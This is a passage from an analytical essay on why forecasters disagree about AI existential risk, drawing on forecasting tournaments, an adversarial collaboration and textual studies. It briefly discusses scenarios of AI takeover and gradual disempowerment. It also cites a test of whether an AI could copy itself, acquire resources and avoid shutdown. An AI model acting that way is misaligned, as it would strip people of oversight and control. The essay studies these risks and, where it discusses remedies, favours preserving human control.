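The substitution test can replace the decline view with a milder belief, either that people resist effectively before they lose control or that they recover after a collapse.

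| Scenario | If people resist effectively | If survivors can rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Not existential | Still existential, because nothing collapses |
| Accumulating harms | Less likely, but a large shock could still cause it | Not existential |
| Collapse of unequal states | May come sooner | Not existential |
| Cultural drift and falling population | Little change | Not existential |

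Only the argument about gradual disempowerment still holds if civilizations can recover after they fall. The cycles that Polybius and Ibn Khaldun described depend on forgetful heirs, successful rebels or outside conquerors, and a worldwide order run by AI might have none of them. Without them, one phase of the cycle would last indefinitely. An AI takeover that killed everyone would also end the cycle, because nobody would be left to start again.

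A few commenters on LessWrong doubt that even this would be an existential catastrophe if some people kept control of the AI systems. The loss might be temporary if those people could later share their power, but if they ruled forever, the result would be the permanent tyranny that Thiel fears.

The table leaves out the harm that resistance could cause. A revolt against an AI-run government could turn into a civil war, and a country that feared losing control might attack another that was racing ahead. Jedlička expects some of these conflicts to be violent. Resistance could therefore prevent permanent disempowerment by causing a collapse. That would be terrible but, if MacAskill is right about recovery, not the worst possible outcome.

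The two beliefs also call for different preparations. Food stores, seed banks and printed manuals would help survivors rebuild, but they would do almost nothing against a decline in which the shops stay full. To stop that kind of decline, people need to be able to switch AI systems off and manage without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends setting up independent fallback systems, maintaining staff skills and rehearsing the return to human control. When ransomware disabled computers across England's health service in May 2017, many hospitals were able to go back to pen and paper because their staff still remembered how. A hospital that had let AI make its diagnoses for twenty years might have nobody left who remembered how to diagnose patients without it.

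## What studies of the debaters and their forecasts show

Replacing a premise shows what an argument depends on, but not why people believe its conclusion. They may form a view of AI through temperament, training or loyalty to colleagues, and later find a view of history that supports it. A few researchers have therefore studied the debaters themselves: they have had opponents debate for weeks, analysed what each camp publishes, and checked old forecasts against events.

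### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated the chances of various disasters. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

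Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for AI risk, and others that the specialists spent too much time with people who agreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller and more intensive study conducted in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

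The skeptics read Karnofsky's essays on the most important century and questioned experts from organizations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarize what the other believed. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These are their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

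| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics' change is too small to mean anything. The median of eleven people is one person's forecast, and the group's mean moved in the opposite direction. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. News of those reactions probably influenced the concerned participants more than the skeptics did.

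Such stubbornness is fairly common among experts. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had collaborated with their opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists usually had new data, whereas nobody in the AI study could check a forecast for 2100.

The study also defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Permanently losing control to AI would not count if the population stayed large and comfortable, so the estimates leave out most of what people fear from gradual disempowerment.

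### Slow change and lost species

Rosenberg and colleagues found that arguments about AI often led back to more general beliefs. The skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans got there. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

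A person could accept both historical assumptions and expect AI to displace humanity over several centuries, because one is about the speed of change and the other is about how the strong treat the weak.

The species comparison also gives mixed evidence. Over roughly the last 50,000 years, South America lost about 80% of its genera of large mammals and North America about 70%, though researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to climate. Africa lost only about 20%. A common explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside people and adapted as human hunting slowly improved, while animals elsewhere met skilled hunters suddenly. If so, the comparison is much more alarming for a fast transition to powerful AI than for a slow one, and the concerned do need a premise about speed.

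The choice of reference class matters here too. Extinction was common among large mammals outside Africa, but fewer than 2% of all known mammal species have died out since 1500, even though humans became far more powerful over that period. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arose, so in this one case a belief about the past changed an estimate of AI risk.

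Neither reference class fits AI very well. People design AI systems and can test them before use, whereas mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. However, people may also hand decisions over to AI because it is cheaper, which mammoths never did with humans.

### When AI takes over, if it does

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But when asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the median skeptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant answered 2045. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

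The skeptics expected obstacles to slow AI over those four centuries. They thought some important tasks would still need people long after AI could do most of the others, and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the concerned. Their position is close to the view that AI is a normal technology, except that it allows for far more capable machines.

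The groups' forecasts were closer together when a survey asked about the next thousand years. The survey covered several bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in well-being.

| When the first bad outcome occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

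Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%. Both groups saw a substantial chance that AI would eventually do terrible harm, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned placed almost all of that risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over centuries.

The dispute is only partly about dates. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, but the median estimate of the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by then was 12% among the concerned and 0.02% among the skeptics. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, or that society would respond in time. The groups' apparent agreement about the next thousand years deserves little weight, because nobody has a record of forecasting over such periods.

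"Skeptic" is a slightly misleading label for this group. One member wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." If the catastrophe were extinction, even the skeptics' median of 0.12% would mean almost ten million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Their estimate is about 170 times lower than the concerned group's, but it still supports a serious effort to reduce the risk.

### Why a test in 2030 would close so little of the gap

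The participants and organizers proposed about 250 "cruxes", events or discoveries that might change people's minds, and most could be checked by 2030. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between the forecasts of the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

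Probability theory gives a reason to expect the gap between the two sides to narrow so little. A consistent forecaster's current estimate is the average of what they would believe after learning each possible answer to a question, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Learning the answer can therefore narrow the gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely each answer is.

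Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and gives the dangerous finding a 50% chance of appearing. The finding would raise their estimate to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 20%. A skeptic puts the risk at 1% and gives the finding a 10% chance, moving to 5.5% if it appears and 0.5% if it doesn't. Without the finding, the gap between them falls from 24 points to 19.5. With it, both people become more worried and the gap rises slightly, to 24.5, so evidence can be important for safety without bringing the two sides closer.

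Some questions would probably push the groups further apart. One was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. The concerned group would find that very informative, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not change their forecasts at all. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were also weak cruxes.

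### Assuming explosive growth

The study's question about growth came closest to a substitution test. The organizers defined "transformative" growth as an increase of more than 15% in world output in any single year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, and the median skeptic gave it 2%. The highest forecast among the skeptics, about 11%, was below the lowest among the concerned participants, 15%.

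Rosenberg and colleagues then compared each person's risk estimate with and without such growth. If the skeptics were calm only because they expected slow change, assuming explosive growth should have made them much more worried.

| Effect of explosive growth on AI risk | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it | 5 | 5 |
| No effect | 0 | 4 |
| Lowers it | 6 | 2 |

The participants disagreed about whether such growth would be reassuring or worrying. Some thought it would show that people could control very capable AI well enough to profit from it, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close. Learning whether it would happen would matter a lot to the concerned participants and hardly at all to the skeptics, and the answer was among those most likely to widen the gap between them.

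This result counts against the idea that views of history explain the whole dispute, but the test isn't clean. Someone who imagines 15% growth in 2060 also learns that humanity survived until then and that businesses managed to use the technology. A proper substitution test would change only the belief about growth.

The organizers chose 22 people because they disagreed and could explain themselves well, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how divided people are in general. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended many of the participants who were concerned about AI risk. The researchers inferred participants' deeper beliefs from their discussions and written reasons, but people may come up with reasons after choosing a forecast. The study is therefore decent evidence of what thoughtful opponents say divides them, but weaker evidence of what actually divides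 them.

### Three readings of what the camps write

Other researchers have looked for historical assumptions in published texts. Fisher and Severini interpret the work of prominent writers, from Henry Adams and Kurzweil to Acemoglu. They identify three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from people who doubt it: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, what timescale suits predictions about technology, and what course technological change will take.

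Their answer to the third question depends on whether innovations or bottlenecks grow faster. If bottlenecks grow faster, technology stagnates. If the two keep pace, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and the result is a Singularity. This is a useful way to sort the arguments, but it undermines their claim that the three questions are not open to scientific proof, because economists can measure how much research each improvement takes, as Bloom and colleagues did for computer chips.

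Fisher and Severini set aside whether transformative AI would be good or bad and first consider whether it will come at all. The forecasting study supports their account on growth, where the two groups' estimates did not overlap, but less so on the arrival of powerful AI, which both groups expected. Their account therefore explains the dispute over transformation better than the dispute over extinction.

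Critics also object to Bostrom's use of expert surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. About two thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters, and researchers who already took human-level AI seriously were more likely to answer. Such a survey can make a date based on belief in the Singularity look credible. But the skeptics in the 2023 study also expected powerful AI, giving it a 90% chance by 2100.

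In September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for articles that connect AI with existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 records and kept 81 after removing duplicates and irrelevant papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper, using a shared list of questions about how it defined AI, how it handled time and probability, and what social and material conditions it discussed.

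Bareis and colleagues found that calculated probabilities and dates were very common in the papers they studied, while almost none discussed who owns AI, where the chips and electricity would come from, or how governments might respond. Most papers assumed that AI would keep growing more capable, which Bareis and colleagues call technological determinism. They count Thorstad as a rare exception because he discusses physical and economic limits.

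The complaint about missing institutions is fair, because a forecast that ignores institutions assumes that correction fails. But the review reports most of its findings as "many" or "a considerable proportion" of papers, so readers can't tell how common each assumption is. It also excludes books and blogs, where much of this debate takes place, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge. They are less reliable on politics, where they credit Thiel and Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, though both men have argued loudly against the people who worry about it.

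Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* is a close comparison of only three texts. The first is a statement of the problem in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction. The second is Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group that studies the harm AI already does to marginalized people. For each text, Oldenburg and Papyshev ask what future it describes, who holds power in that future, what role science plays, and how much choice people have.

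They conclude that all three are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy: a global halt, free markets or grassroots control. They call this "critical juncture logic", which closely resembles a punctuated view of history in which the present is the break.

The three texts all assume that moderate measures will fail, and that assumption deserves more scrutiny than it gets. But "deterministic" is the wrong word for the similarity. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation isn't a fatalist. Likewise, someone who calls for an international agreement to stop AI must believe that it could change what happens, while Land and Mechanize's founders believe it could not.

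### Does the history cause the conclusion?

Even a perfect reading of these texts would show only that a view of history and a conclusion about AI appear together. The view may have led the writer to the conclusion, the writer may have reached the conclusion first and then chosen a view of history to support it, or something else may have produced both.

Many things besides a person's view of history could shape their position on AI risk. Fisher and Severini recount Hinton's suggestion that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in mood, and that he worries because he is "mildly depressed". An investor in AI companies has reasons to want faster development whatever he thinks about the Industrial Revolution. In the forecasting study, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would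 mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, but the result also suggests that someone could pick up a view of history and an estimate of risk from the same friends, without deriving either from the other.

People who share a view of history can still reach different conclusions about AI risk. Kurzweil and many of the people who fear extinction all expect an enormous acceleration, but Kurzweil welcomes it. Different beliefs about conflict or correction must explain the disagreement. A person might also come to fear AI without any particular view of history, by watching systems break out of their tests.

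The substitution test avoids this problem because it applies to the argument, regardless of why the writer believes it. An argument can depend heavily on a premise that did not influence its author, who may have added it for readers.

### What the scored forecasts show

Forecasts offer harder evidence, because some of them have come due. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament compares the answers with what 169 participants had predicted. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the average probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

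| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The median specialist had expected that in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

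If these four results were independent, they would favour the specialists' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they all largely reflect the fact that language models improved faster than expected. The specialists' average probability was 24.6% and the other forecasters' was 9.7%, so a safer figure is 2.5 to 1, which is a reason to prefer the specialists on the speed of AI, though not an overwhelming one.

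Expecting fast change did not help forecasters elsewhere. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the specialists 600,000. In both cases the specialists expected faster progress and missed by more. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

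Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. The skeptics' belief in slow change is therefore a good habit when predicting many things at once, from treaties to the price of hydrogen, but it worked badly on AI, where the trend was already steep. The two rules give the same forecast when a trend is flat, but on a steep trend only the second predicts large changes.

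### Why good forecasts of AI don't settle the danger

These results badly weaken the assumption that AI itself will improve slowly. They affect the skeptics' estimate of existential catastrophe much less, because that estimate never depended mainly on AI arriving slowly. The skeptics in the 2023 study already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. Raising that to 100%, with everything else fixed, would raise their median estimate of catastrophe from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

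The effect is larger if faster progress moves the skeptics' whole timetable forward. If everything they expected happened fifty years sooner, and they had spread their 12% risk of a bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 evenly over that century, half of that risk would fall before 2100. Their estimate for this century would nearly double, from 7.6% to roughly 14%. The new estimate would still be well below the concerned group's 35%, and it covers many outcomes less terrible than extinction.

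The Forecasting Research Institute also found essentially no correlation between participants' accuracy on the early questions and their estimates of existential risk, so the scores don't show whether to trust the skeptics or the concerned on the later questions. The total score is a poor measure of judgement about AI because it also covers hydrogen, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Even perfect forecasts of AI results on mathematics tests wouldn't show that someone understands how an AI system's aims develop.

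Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such forecasts is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes are hard to find. A few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about the long-term risk. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2023 and 2100, with the risk spread evenly, expects humanity to reach 2030 safely with 98% probability. A skeptic puts that probability at nearly 100%. If 2030 arrives without a catastrophe, the evidence will favour the skeptic by only about 1.02 to 1.

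More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. If he does, that would be more evidence against the expectation of slow change, but it wouldn't settle whether people can control AGI.

### An experiment on historical assumptions

A randomized experiment could isolate the effect of historical assumptions on forecasts about AI. Researchers would ask several hundred people, including skeptics and people who fear catastrophe, for separate estimates of timing, speed, conflict and correction. Everyone would then read the same summary of current AI systems and one of three randomly assigned essays. One essay would present history as slow adaptation, using cases such as the electric motor. Another would present it as a few great breaks, using farming and industry as examples. The third would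 be equally long and well written but would not discuss the shape of history.

The researchers would then check whether the essays had changed people's expectations about something other than AI, such as the spread of a new source of energy. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether a failed experiment meant that views of history don't affect forecasts or that nobody believed the essays. They would ask for all the estimates again, immediately and after a month. If views of history affect forecasts as the substitution test suggests, the estimates for timing and speed should change most and the estimate for conflict hardly at all.

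Such a study would need far more than 22 people. Estimates of AI risk vary so widely that an 80% chance of detecting a 50% change in the odds might require about 380 people in each group, assuming the natural logarithm of the odds has a standard deviation of 2. Measuring everyone before and after would reduce this to about 75 per group if the two sets of answers correlated at 0.9.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment. None of the text studies tried to change anyone's beliefs, and the 2023 collaboration did not randomly assign its participants a view of history. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymized forecasts, so other researchers could check whether growth expectations correlate with risk estimates within each group. With eleven people in each group, however, they could detect only a very strong correlation, and it would not establish causation.

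Participants in the experiment might guess what the researchers wanted, and an hour with an essay is unlikely to undo a view somebody has held for twenty years. The essay about great breaks would also be hard to write without making people more pessimistic about governments, because most accounts of the Industrial Revolution include governments that reacted late. The researchers could vary the speed of change and the quality of the response separately, so that some participants read about a sudden change that people handled well and others about a slow one that they handled badly.
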